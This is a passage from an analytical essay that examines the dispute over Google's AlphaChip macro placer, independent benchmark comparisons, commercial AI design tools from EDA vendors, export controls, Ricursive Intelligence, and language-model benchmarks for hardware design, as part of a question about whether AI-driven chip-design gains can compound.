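Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the paper's authors, in March 2022. He sued under California's whistleblower laws and alleged fraud in the AlphaChip research. His amended complaint was milder about the technology itself, describing the results of a fair comparison as "decidedly mixed" (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement that Chatterjee had told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The judge let the case proceed in 2023, and the two sides settled in May 2024, so no court has ruled on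 the allegations.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran the main outside test, reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They had to reconstruct two parts of the method that Google had released only as compiled programs, and they concluded that human experts and simulated annealing usually produced better layouts. Andrew Kahng, the senior author, had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary to accompany it. In September 2023 *Nature* retracted the commentary, explaining that new information about Google's methods had changed Kahng's assessment. The editors also attached a note to the Google paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims.

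A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as telling them there was "little that actually needs correcting". This counts against the accusations of misconduct, but it is much weaker evidence about how AlphaChip compares with tools that the original paper did not test.

*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published a version of Markov's critique in late 2024. Goldie and colleagues replied in November with *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that Markov had co-written "Stronger Baselines" while presenting it as separate evidence, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The association has since attached an expression of concern to Markov's article and is investigating its content and "transparency of disclosure". According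 to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the notice was still in place in 2026. In December 2024 the magazine's editor-in-chief invited Google's researchers to submit their technical reply for peer review.

Other participants besides Markov have a stake in the outcome. Kahng helped write RePlAce, one of the programs in the comparison, and supervised Markov's doctorate. Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, the chip-design company in which Sequoia invested. With so many interested parties, the most useful evidence comes from experiments that other people can rerun.

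An engineering journal accepted the updated San Diego assessment of AlphaChip in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. For the update, Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests with changes meant to answer Google's criticisms, and put their data and scripts online. Google does not appear to have published a reply.

### Nine test cases

The updated assessment uses three open-source designs. Ariane is the smallest, with 133 macros. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220, and MemPool Group has 324 macros and about 2.6 million standard cells. Cheng and colleagues created nine cases by laying out each design in three technologies: an open 45-nanometre library, a commercial 12-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries and an academic 7-nanometre kit called ASAP7.

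For each case, they compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's commercial macro placer, and layouts by human experts. They ran AlphaChip both from scratch and with the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. Cadence's software then finished every layout by placing the standard cells, building the clock network and routing the wires, so the final measurements come from completed wiring. This setup could favor Cadence's macro placer, but it gives no obvious advantage to simulated annealing.

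Simulated annealing starts with a rough layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. The program keeps changes that lower the proxy cost. Early in the run, it also keeps some that raise it, which helps the search escape layouts that no single change would improve. Cheng and colleagues ran 80 of these searches at once. At nine points in each run, the program copied the eight best layouts to all 80 searches and let them continue separately.

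Annealing produced shorter routed wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six. On BlackParrot it used 13% to 18% less wire. AlphaChip did better only on MemPool, where it had a lower proxy cost in three cases and used about 2% less wire in two. MemPool is the largest design, and annealing had time for only a quarter as many rounds of changes on it as on Ariane. AlphaChip may therefore catch up with annealing as designs grow.

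AlphaChip did better on timing. Cheng and colleagues report that it had less total lateness in six of the nine cases, although their results table appears to show five. But total lateness varies so much from run to run that a single run per case can't show which method is better on timing. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, the main comparison gives 105 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and 141 for annealing. When Cheng and colleagues repeated annealing with ten random seeds, 141 was the worst result and the average was 94. Nine runs of AlphaChip from scratch ranged from 60 to 355.

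The wire results vary much less. Across those same runs, annealing used an average of 11% less wire than AlphaChip trained from scratch. That difference is about seven times the typical variation between AlphaChip runs.

AlphaChip faced stronger competition than annealing. Cadence's macro placer produced wires 8.5% to 34% shorter than AlphaChip's in all nine cases and had less total lateness in six. Human experts took less than 12 hours per design and beat AlphaChip on most final measures in five of the six cases involving the two larger designs. AlphaChip used less wire than the human expert on Ariane in two of the three technologies.

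AlphaChip also used far more computing than the other methods. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the pre-trained version took about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten CPUs. Annealing took 896 and Cadence's tool fewer than three. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, that is roughly $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for annealing. These sums would matter to a university but hardly to Google, which spends far more on a single TPU design, so the quality of the layouts is the more important result.

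Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip could succeed in one training run and fail in the next, even on the same machine with the same design, settings and random seed. When a run fails, engineers have to start again without knowing what went wrong.

### Google's objections

Goldie and colleagues made four main objections to the 2023 assessment. The most serious was that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained AlphaChip, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, before it had ever seen a game. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, found that AlphaChip needed 35% more wire than RePlAce on average over 18 chips. The same objection applies to his comparison because he took AlphaChip's results from the San Diego group.

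The updated assessment suggests that Google was partly right about pre-training. On BlackParrot, the pre-trained AlphaChip used 16% to 31% less wire than the version trained from scratch. The pre-trained version also succeeded on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, where training from scratch had failed. On the ordinary Ariane, though, pre-training saved little time, whereas Google's researchers had reported that training from scratch took five times as long. More importantly, annealing and Cadence's tool usually beat even the pre-trained network.

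Part of the objection remains unanswered. A company that wanted to use AlphaChip seriously would pre-train it on its own earlier chips, as Google did. Cheng and colleagues tried something similar, using copies of their designs that they altered by flipping them or shifting their outer connections. The resulting network did worse on Ariane than Google's. Some pre-training runs on MemPool failed altogether, including all those at 12 nanometres. Outsiders have therefore not yet reproduced the kind of pre-training that Google considers AlphaChip's main advantage.

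Goldie and colleagues also complained that the 2023 assessment used too little computing power. It used 26 parallel processes to generate practice layouts, while Google had used 512, and 8 graphics processors to Google's 16. Cheng and colleagues then raised the number of processes to 256 but kept 8 graphics processors. They argue that the remaining shortfall slows training but does not make the layouts worse, and they allowed for longer runs.

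This answer seems reasonable. The follow-up experiment that Goldie and colleagues cite to show the value of more computing used at most eight graphics processors. The San Diego runs on Google's own version of Ariane also reached a slightly better proxy cost than Google's reference run. Still, using Google's exact settings would have been better, since the argument has gone on for so long.

The third objection was that Cheng and colleagues had stopped training too early. In the update they doubled the usual length to 400 iterations and restarted failed runs at least twice. The pre-trained AlphaChip then produced a layout in all nine cases, but training from scratch still failed on MemPool at 7 nanometres. Cheng and colleagues capped the runs because of their cost, so longer training might have helped in some cases, though Google has not shown how much.

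The fourth objection was that the chip technologies tested were too old. The 2023 tests used 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre processes, while Google designs its chips at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring gets crowded sooner. The update added the academic 7-nanometre kit and Google's Ariane, which uses TSMC's 7-nanometre process. On that version of Ariane, annealing used an estimated 14% less wire than AlphaChip, and Cadence's tool used 21% less.

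These figures are estimates because Google's public files lack the information needed for full routing. Six of the nine main cases still use the older technologies. Cheng and colleagues kept the same proxy weights throughout, although Google's engineers had advised adjusting them for older processes. Nobody has published a full comparison in a commercial process as advanced as those Google uses, so this is the least resolved of the four objections.

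Goldie and colleagues argued, less convincingly, that it was unfair to compare AlphaChip with closed-source commercial software released years later, which might even have copied their ideas. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested the 2019 version of Cadence's tool on Ariane at 7 nanometres, and its layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's. Release dates matter only for deciding who deserves credit, since a company choosing a tool today can use the latest version of each.

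By the same reasoning, a fair test should include the latest AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues wanted to assess the method in the *Nature* paper, so their main comparison left out DREAMPlace, which Google now recommends for placing the cell clusters. They also ran some tests with DREAMPlace but left the results out of the journal article on the reviewers' advice. The published results may therefore understate what a current user of AlphaChip could achieve.

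One criticism of Google has not held up well. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues reported that AlphaChip benefited from a rough initial placement made by commercial software, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Omitting this placement appeared to lengthen the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues called that experiment contrived and reported that omitting the initial placement did not reduce quality on a TPU block. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer code, the initial placement made little difference.

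### Why a better proxy cost can mean a worse chip

Markov had doubts about AlphaChip's design before the San Diego results. An early mistake can constrain every later placement, while annealing can go back and swap two macros. The coarse grid also limits where macros can go. He was especially critical of the proxy cost because it contains no timing analysis, yet Google claimed improvements in timing.

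Cheng and colleagues' results for Ariane at 7 nanometres show how misleading the proxy cost can be. The table is sorted from the best proxy cost to the worst, and lower is better in every column.

| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Power (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.928 | 0.89 | 141 | 503 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.950 | 1.01 | 105 | 505 |
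| Cadence | 1.233 | 0.84 | 146 | 504 |
| RePlAce | 1.266 | 0.92 | 124 | 504 |
| Human expert | 1.461 | 1.18 | 82 | 508 |

Cadence's layout has a proxy cost 30% higher than AlphaChip's but uses 17% less wire. Its proxy cost is higher because the proxy penalizes crowding, and Cadence packed the block more tightly. Despite the crowding, the routing software finished all five layouts without breaking the design rules. AlphaChip's wires were longer because it spread the components out more than routing required.

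The ranking also depends on the weights. With the much smaller penalties for crowding printed in the *Nature* paper, Cadence's layout would beat AlphaChip's, 0.125 to 0.139, though AlphaChip would presumably have produced a different layout if trained with those weights. The human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost and the longest wires but the least lateness, which may be partly luck, given how noisy the timing results are.

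Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with one another. They measured how well the proxy cost predicted the final results, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total lateness. If two of these layouts were picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost would have shorter wires about 70% of the time but less total lateness only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

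Goldie and colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this test for including only layouts with a low proxy cost and only one 45-nanometre design. The new version uses a 7-nanometre design but still excludes poor layouts. Excluding them tends to weaken a correlation, and the proxy may be quite good at telling a terrible layout from a decent one. But engineers mostly need to choose among decent layouts, and the proxy is little help in comparing the timing of those.

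Wire length is an imperfect measure of a chip's quality. On Ariane, the difference between the longest and shortest wiring was 29%, but power differed by only 1%. On BlackParrot at 12 nanometres, Cadence used 34% less wire than AlphaChip and 5% less power. The connection was closer on MemPool in the same process, where 14% less wire came with 8% less power. If TPU blocks behave like these designs, the 6.2% saving in wire that Google reports for Trillium could reduce the power used by the blocks concerned by anywhere from almost nothing to 3% or 4%. That range is directly relevant to the second premise.

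### Could both sides be right?

Google's use of AlphaChip in several generations of TPU is real evidence in its favor. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov suggested Google might have accepted inferior layouts to support its research paper. They call this absurd. It seems unlikely, because TPUs are central to a multibillion-dollar business and the team that designs them has strong reason to reject a layout that would make a chip slower.

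But production use shows only that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to ship, as were layouts that engineers made by hand. Another tool might have done somewhat better, and nobody outside Google knows how thoroughly the TPU team tested alternatives. If the engineers kept AlphaChip's layouts only for blocks where they beat the alternatives, the average savings that Google reports would also overstate its savings on a typical block.

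Google's blind study is better evidence for the first premise because it compared AlphaChip directly with two commercial tools on the right kind of blocks, and AlphaChip won clearly. But Google ran the study itself in 2020 and published only the rankings, so readers can't tell how large the differences were or how well Google had set up the commercial tools. Those tools have also had six years to improve.

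AlphaChip quite possibly does well on TPU blocks and poorly on most other designs. It learned from TPU blocks, and new TPU blocks probably resemble those more than they resemble BlackParrot. The San Diego group never had those blocks or the training data. "Stronger Baselines" did include TPU blocks, but Google disputes its results, and the authors never published it. If AlphaChip's skill is this specialized, the first premise could be true for Google but false for almost everyone else. Google would still have an advantage, since it needs good layouts only for its own chips.

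The public evidence so far goes against the first premise for open designs, where an ordinary commercial tool outperformed AlphaChip with a tiny fraction of the computing. For TPUs, the premise depends on Google's own claims. Google has more relevant experience than its critics, but it has also had years to publish a comparison that others could check. Google and DeepMind did not provide any benchmark results when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them in 2024.

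### A test that would settle it

Google could answer much of the criticism without revealing anything about its TPUs. The San Diego designs are now public, so Google's engineers could run the latest AlphaChip on them with the settings and pre-training they thought best, then publish the macro positions. Anyone with a Cadence licence could finish the layouts and measure the results. If AlphaChip won, Cheng and colleagues had probably run it badly, but Google could no longer blame the setup if AlphaChip lost again.

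Even then, AlphaChip might still be better on TPU blocks. To test this, Google would have to give a neutral laboratory confidential access to blocks from a recent TPU that AlphaChip had never seen. Google, Cadence and an annealing team could each prepare layouts within the same time limit, with several runs per block to allow for luck. The laboratory would then route every layout in the real manufacturing process and compare power and timing without knowing which tool produced each one. Vendors would have to waive the licence terms that forbid public comparisons. Cadence and Synopsys have already relaxed their rules enough for the San Diego group to publish its scripts, so this may be possible.

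The size of any advantage would also matter. If AlphaChip's layouts used 1% less power than the best commercial layouts, the first premise would be true, but Google would have very little to compound. If they used 10% less, the later premises would deserve much closer attention.

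## Commercial AI design tools and how fast a design lead spreads

Google built AlphaChip for its own chips, but most chip companies buy their AI design tools from the same vendors as their competitors, namely Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. This makes the EDA market a good test of the fifth premise, that the holder of a gain can keep it from rivals. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the three vendors' combined market share at over 85% and their total 2025 revenue at about $16 billion.

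### Searching the settings of existing software

Engineers using EDA software choose many settings for each block, such as how tightly to pack the cells, the routing software's effort level, and the target clock speed. The settings affect one another, and a run can take days even for a small block, so engineers can test only a few combinations by hand.

Synopsys launched DSO.ai in March 2020 to automate this search, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. These programs run the ordinary design software several times with different settings and measure the power, performance and area of each result. They then try more combinations like the ones that did well until they meet the targets or run out of time. They can also reuse what they learn. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Limits Of AI's Role In EDA Tools*, Rob Knoth of Cadence describes taking a recipe that worked on one block and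 using it on another. He says this kind of optimization uses reinforcement learning, not language models.

Conference slides from Synopsys (2025) give the example of moving a processor core from a 5-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. The standard settings produced a core that ran at 1.85 gigahertz and used 28.4 milliwatts. After 15 automatic runs in one day, DSO.ai produced a version that ran at 2.15 gigahertz and used 29.4 milliwatts, which is 16% faster for 3.5% more power. But the standard settings are only a starting point, and the slides don't show what an experienced engineer could have achieved with 15 runs.

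Andrew Kahng, who led the San Diego tests of AlphaChip, calls this approach machine learning "around" the tool. AlphaChip uses learning "inside" the tool, because it replaces the algorithm that places the macros. Kahng (2024), in *Solvers, Engines, Tools and Flows*, counts DSO.ai and Cerebrus among the field's successes and says learning inside the tools has been harder. The existing algorithms are strong after decades of work, and reinforcement learning has needed too much data to handle designs of realistic size.

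Thomas Andersen, Synopsys's vice-president for AI and machine learning, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in core EDA algorithms had not "really panned out". According to Synopsys, he was one of the employees who first proposed DSO.ai, after seeing AlphaGo's victories. That gives him an interest in DSO.ai as the alternative, but Synopsys would also have had good reason to sell a better placement algorithm if it had found one. His remark doesn't rule out smaller uses of machine learning inside the tools. Michal Siwinski of the chip-technology company Arteris told Semiconductor Engineering that almost every modern tool already includes some machine learning.

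A program that runs a design tool many times with different settings can find better layouts even if it learns very little from the runs. Kahng reports that changing the target clock period by a tenth of a picosecond, which should make no practical difference, may change the final area by 10%. Because results vary this much, keeping the best of many layouts helps even if the program picks the settings at random.

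Suppose luck alone makes results vary with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of 15 runs will on average be about 3.5% better than a typical run, and the best of 100 about 5% better. To show that the learning matters, a vendor would have to beat a random search with the same number of runs. In this example, nearly seven times as much computing adds only 1.5 percentage points, so the third premise, that more compute improves the next round of design work, may hold only weakly for these tools.

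### The vendors' figures

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Synopsys has reported more than 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai, as well as a more than threefold rise in productivity and power savings of up to 25% for customers including STMicroelectronics and SK hynix. AnandTech's *Cadence Cerebrus to Enable Chip Design with ML* describes two early Cerebrus projects with smaller savings.

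In 2026 all three vendors promoted agents, which use a language model to run design tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collected the claims made for these agents. The table lists selected claims for both generations of tools.

| Tool | Claimed gain | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | Up to 25% less power | Best customer result |
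| Cerebrus | 3% less total power | A 5-nanometre mobile processor |
| Cerebrus | 17% less leakage power | A 12-nanometre processor core |
| Synopsys agents, March 2026 | 2 times as fast, up to 5 in some cases | From specification to verified RTL, against a team effort of four to six months |
| Cadence agents, June 2026 | Over 40 times as fast | One round of RTL validation, cut from five weeks to under a day |
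| Synopsys agents, July 2026 | Up to 50 times as fast | Time to validated RTL, against Synopsys's own tools without agents |
| Synopsys agents at Fujitsu, September 2026 | 10% to 30% more productive | Writing RTL |

These are customer stories without controls. Nobody had equally good teams design the same chip with and without the AI, and vendors have little reason to publicize disappointing projects. A claim of "up to 25%" could be true even if the typical saving were 3%. The 17% saving applies only to leakage, the power that transistors waste when they aren't switching, so the saving in total power would have been smaller unless other power use fell by at least as much in percentage terms.

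The largest claims for agents are about writing and checking RTL, where an agent can quickly check in a simulator whether a change worked. Physical design is harder to speed up with agents. Knoth told Tom's Hardware that a single call to a physical design tool can take hours or days. An agent can choose the next experiment faster than an engineer, but it still has to wait for the same software to finish.

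Almost no independent measurements exist. Tom's Hardware found that every claim of a speed improvement came from a vendor or a vendor's customer. The only evaluator Synopsys named in July was AMD, which gave an endorsement but no analysis. Restrictive software licences make it harder for customers to publish their own tests, and they also kept Google from naming the tools it compared with AlphaChip.

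Academic reviewers offer the closest thing to an outside assessment. In *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D*, Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2026) say most existing AI methods for chip design are narrow and have an "incremental" effect on design time. They expect more from agents that can rewrite the design software itself, but they have a stake in that forecast because they work on such agents.

### How a gain reaches rivals

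EDA vendors earn more by selling a good tool to every chip company than by reserving it for one. Synopsys' *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained* says customers will "lease or buy" its agents. Cadence named Nvidia, Qualcomm and Altera as early users of its 2026 agent. Samsung's foundry began offering Cerebrus to its partners soon after Cerebrus launched, so one sale made the tool available to many design teams.

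The vendors also copy or match one another. Cerebrus appeared a little over a year after DSO.ai, but by 2026 the gap had almost disappeared. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, reports that all three vendors announced new agents built on Nvidia's software at the same conference in July.

Early customers get a head start. AMD was already using two workflows that Synopsys had developed with Microsoft when Synopsys (2026) announced them in July. Synopsys plans to make its wider range of agents generally available at the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. That would give AMD a head start of about five months, which is shorter than even the nine months OpenAI says it took to design its own chip. AMD's rivals could therefore buy similar tools before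 AMD had used them to take one new chip from first design to tape-out, and a lead would have to last several chip generations to compound.

Tools built in-house can spread too. OpenAI began using its models to help design its Jalapeño chip in early 2025 and has since used them to improve AMD's processors. On 30 September 2026 it agreed with Synopsys to develop and sell GPT-Synopsys, a model for chip designers that is trained to operate Synopsys's software. The move from internal use to an agreement to sell took under two years, though the product has no release date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that better chips from GPT-Synopsys customers will help OpenAI build better AI. A company that buys most of its chips has good reason to help its suppliers, while Nvidia has much less reason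 to help its competitor AMD.

Know-how also spreads when employees change jobs. Stelios Diamantidis, another of the employees who proposed DSO.ai, is now chief product officer at the start-up Cognichip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. The two lead researchers on AlphaChip left Google and now run a company that hopes to sell tools to Google's competitors.

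Competitors can benefit even when a company's chips help design their successors. Synopsys (2026) says one of its circuit simulators runs 18 times as fast on graphics processors, so Nvidia's chips can speed up the design of later Nvidia chips. The compounding argument depends on this kind of feedback loop. But other chip companies can also buy the processors from Nvidia and the simulator from Synopsys.

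### What a company can keep to itself

Design data spreads much more slowly than software. Nvidia trains specialized models on its own RTL, documentation and engineering records, which EDA vendors can't use, as Tom's Hardware points out. One of these models is ChipNeMo, a language model adapted for chip design. Ghose and colleagues explain that its developers took a general model and trained it further on chip-design material, then on scripts written by experts. This helps it write the scripts that control design tools. AMD could copy the method, but it would have to use its own data.

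Vendors' privacy rules help protect such a lead. OpenAI and Synopsys say they won't train GPT-Synopsys on customers' data, so what the model learns on one company's chip shouldn't reach another company through the vendor. In 2018 Kahng hoped that vendors, chip designers and researchers would pool data and build better tools together. By 2024 he reported that this hadn't happened, and he thought companies were unlikely to start sharing.

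A private archive could also compound. A larger archive might produce a better model, which would help engineers design the next chip, and that chip would add more data to the archive. But, as with AlphaChip's training data, most of those records would exist anyway. Older data may also lose value. Ghose and colleagues note that earlier machine-learning methods were closely tied to a particular design stage, manufacturing process or style of chip, and struggled when any of these changed. Language models may adapt better.

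Some of the most valuable knowledge isn't in the archive. Andersen (2025), in *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer*, argues that chip projects still depend on experienced engineers to make decisions that aren't recorded in any specification. Neither a vendor nor a rival can easily copy that knowledge, although a rival can hire the engineers.

Private experience with tools such as DSO.ai may give a company fairly little advantage. If 15 runs in a day are enough to tune a small core, a competitor without any records of past runs can soon catch up on that core. Catching up would take longer on a large block where each run lasts several days. Wealthy companies can buy more licences and servers to do more runs at once, but the returns from extra runs diminish quickly.

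Nvidia's data is a better candidate for a lasting advantage because it covers many years and many stages of design. Nobody outside the company knows how much its models gain from that data, or how much the resulting chips improve. Nvidia also held a strong position before it had these models, so its success isn't evidence of how much they contribute.

### Export controls and Chinese design software

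Governments can stop a tool from spreading even when its vendor wants to sell it. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to export EDA software to China. Synopsys stopped taking new orders there and suspended its financial forecasts. The department lifted the requirement on 2 July, after China agreed in a trade deal to ease its limits on exports of rare-earth metals.

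The restrictions lasted about six weeks, much less time than a chip project takes, but Synopsys later said they had disrupted the start of new designs in China and hurt its sales. A ban lasting years could have a much larger effect, because customers would lose updates and support as well as new tools. But it would only limit the spread between countries, since AMD, Nvidia and Google could still buy the same software.

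Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. The largest of these, Empyrean, came under state control in December 2024, so China's effort to build its own EDA industry began before the 2025 restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that Empyrean's chairman claimed in September 2026 that one of the company's agents had cut a layout task from four weeks to one. Empyrean also says it has cut some verification work from two or three months to less than one.

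If these claims are accurate, a Chinese vendor was offering its own agents within months of the American ones. However, the claims are no better verified than the American vendors' claims, and speeding up one layout task is much easier than supplying every tool for an advanced chip. All EDA companies outside the big three, including Chinese ones, share less than 15% of the market. A long ban would probably still hurt China considerably.

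### Ricursive's bet on the loop

Ricursive Intelligence is the company most openly committed to the idea that AI and chips can improve each other. AlphaChip's lead researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, launched it in December 2025. It raised $35 million at a $750 million valuation, according to Converge Digest's *Ricursive Intelligence Aims to Accelerate Semiconductor Design* (2025). Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the company, reports that it raised another $300 million less than two months later at a $4 billion valuation, with Nvidia's venture arm among the investors. The analyst Jon Peddie notes that it had fewer than ten employees at the time. The company had no product, so investors were betting on the founders.

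Ricursive's aim, according to its entry in a conference directory (DAC's *Ricursive*), is "recursively accelerating the path to artificial superintelligence". In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast by one of the company's investors, the founders say they first want to shorten the design process for existing chip companies. Later they want to let any company with enough computing work order a custom chip without employing hundreds of designers. They call such companies "designless", by analogy with "fabless" companies such as Nvidia, which have no factories.

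Mirhoseini thinks general language models may not be enough for chip design. Much of the work involves arranging millions of connected parts under strict physical limits, and she thinks this needs fast, specialized systems that a language model can call repeatedly. Ricursive plans to use both kinds of system. If she is right, narrow systems will remain important even as general models take over the code.

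Ricursive's founders hope to get around the shortage of design data by generating far more artificial examples than customers could supply. This would also let them keep each customer's designs private. But artificial designs have to resemble real ones closely enough for a model trained on them to work on real chips, and the San Diego group had little success when it pre-trained AlphaChip on altered copies of public designs. Synthetic data also may not set Ricursive apart for long, because Cognichip already claims a training set of more than ten million samples, some of them synthetic.

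According to Infobae, the founders said at the 2026 TechCrunch Disrupt conference that their system optimizes a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. That would be a considerable achievement, since Kahng explains that engineers divide chips up because the running time of placement and routing software grows faster than the size of the design. The founders said they would give more details of the unusual layouts later.

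Goldie also spoke of designing a chip in a week. By the estimates given earlier, a leading chip takes 18 to 36 months to design and about another six to manufacture, so a one-week design would make the whole cycle roughly four to seven times faster. This speedup is the best argument for Ricursive's approach, since shorter rounds speed up the loop. But each round might also bring a smaller improvement, and each new chip would need another expensive set of masks.

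Ricursive may not be able to shorten the whole chip design process very much. *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, says the company is targeting the stages from synthesis to sign-off. Functional verification, which takes about half of project time by Siemens EDA's figures, comes mostly before those stages. Even if Ricursive eliminated all the other work, the process would still take about half as long as it does now.

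By late 2026 Ricursive could cite AlphaChip's use in four generations of TPU and several award-winning papers by members of its team. It doesn't appear to have published a test of its new system against commercial tools, and it had not announced a chip made with the system. In the podcast, recorded shortly after Ricursive was founded, Goldie said the company would release its first product within a year. Infobae reports that Ricursive announced no contracts with manufacturers and no dates for mass production.

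Ricursive's business plan also makes it harder for any one chip company to keep a lead. Its founders name Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek as possible first customers and say they want to offer the product broadly. Ricursive could change course and keep its best tools for its own chips, but it would then have to join the queue for wafers and memory.

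## General language models doing the work of specialist chip tools

AlphaChip and DSO.ai do only chip design. The compounding argument holds only if narrow systems like these outperform the best alternative, and for a growing share of chip design, that alternative may be a general language model.

### From ChipNeMo to general models

Nvidia's ChipNeMo, from 2023, was an early attempt to make a language model useful to chip engineers by giving it extra training on chip-design material. This made sense because general models learn mostly from public text, little of which is about designing chips. Pinckney, Deng and colleagues point out in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) that RTL makes up only a small fraction of the public code on GitHub, and that companies keep much of their design knowledge private.

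Pinckney and colleagues, who also work at Nvidia, created a benchmark called CVDP to measure how well language models design hardware. About 35 engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and 783 passed the quality checks. In a typical problem, the model receives a specification or some existing code and has to write a circuit block, fix a bug or write a test. Software usually checks the answer by running it in a circuit simulator.

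The best model in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34% of the code-writing problems at the first attempt. It fixed 53% of the bugs but passed only 6% of the problems that involved writing checkers, the code that tests whether a simulated circuit behaved correctly. The low checker score was a serious weakness because checkers are part of verification, the largest job in chip design.

The table adds two later sets of scores, one from March in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) and one from May on Wizwand's *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, a page that collects benchmark results.

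| Date | Model | Type | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 34% | All code writing |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 58.6% | Code writing, probably without tests |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 50.7% | Same as above |
| March 2026 | GPT Codex-5.3 | General | 49.7% | Same as above |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | General | 44% | Specification to RTL only |
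| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 42.8% | Same as above |
| May 2026 | ChipMATE agents | Specialist | 40.4% | Same as above |
| May 2026 | CodeV-R1 | Specialist | 26.8% | Same as above |

The rise from 34% to 59% exaggerates the progress, because the March scores probably leave out the test-writing categories. Those categories need a commercial simulator from Cadence, and Yubeaton and colleagues used open-source tools. The March scores also all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 302, close to the 305 that remain without those categories. On the other categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results from June 2025 average about 43%. Going from 43% to 59% in nine months is still fast, but that comparison excludes test writing, which models had done worst.

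In the May test, GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 3.6 points more than ChipMATE, a set of agents that use a model trained for Verilog. ChipMATE's developers appear to have produced the figures themselves, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased towards GPT-5.5. But ChipMATE came close with a model of only 9 billion parameters, which a company could run cheaply on its own machines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48% on this category in June 2025, more than any model in the May test, but scores from different tests aren't comparable.

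Nvidia now promotes a general model for the same work. Nvidia reports that its Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest average pass rate in a comparison of open models on RTL coding, and that it used 71% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. The company hasn't given up on specialized models like ChipNeMo, though.

All of these problems are much smaller than real design work, and the models receive only the files they need. *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*, from the chip-industry consortium Si2, describes a June 2026 update that added 100 problems from more than 40 open-source projects, including larger ones. Independent checks are also becoming easier to find. Si2's *Introducing the LBC Bench Leaderboard* describes a public ranking with badges for results that outsiders have verified. The table has no scores for GPT-Astra, the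 newer model that OpenAI uses to program its own chip, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A single attempt at a problem is a poor test of what a language model can do when software can score its answers automatically. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, makes many attempts and keeps the best. An engineer supplies a working program and a way to score it, such as its running time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the cycle that follows:

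1. The software picks earlier versions of the program from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplies deeper suggestions.
3. An evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
4. The new versions go into the database with their scores, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which ones to use in later prompts.

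The method can work even if most of Gemini's proposals are wrong, because bad versions score badly and are discarded. Its results are only as good as the scoring, so it suits designing a circuit or a scheduling rule but not deciding what kind of chip customers will want in three years.

Google DeepMind reported four improvements to AI infrastructure:

- A new rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average.
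- A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, became 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of it.
- A kernel for attention, the operation with which a language model relates words to one another, became up to 32.5% faster on graphics processors.
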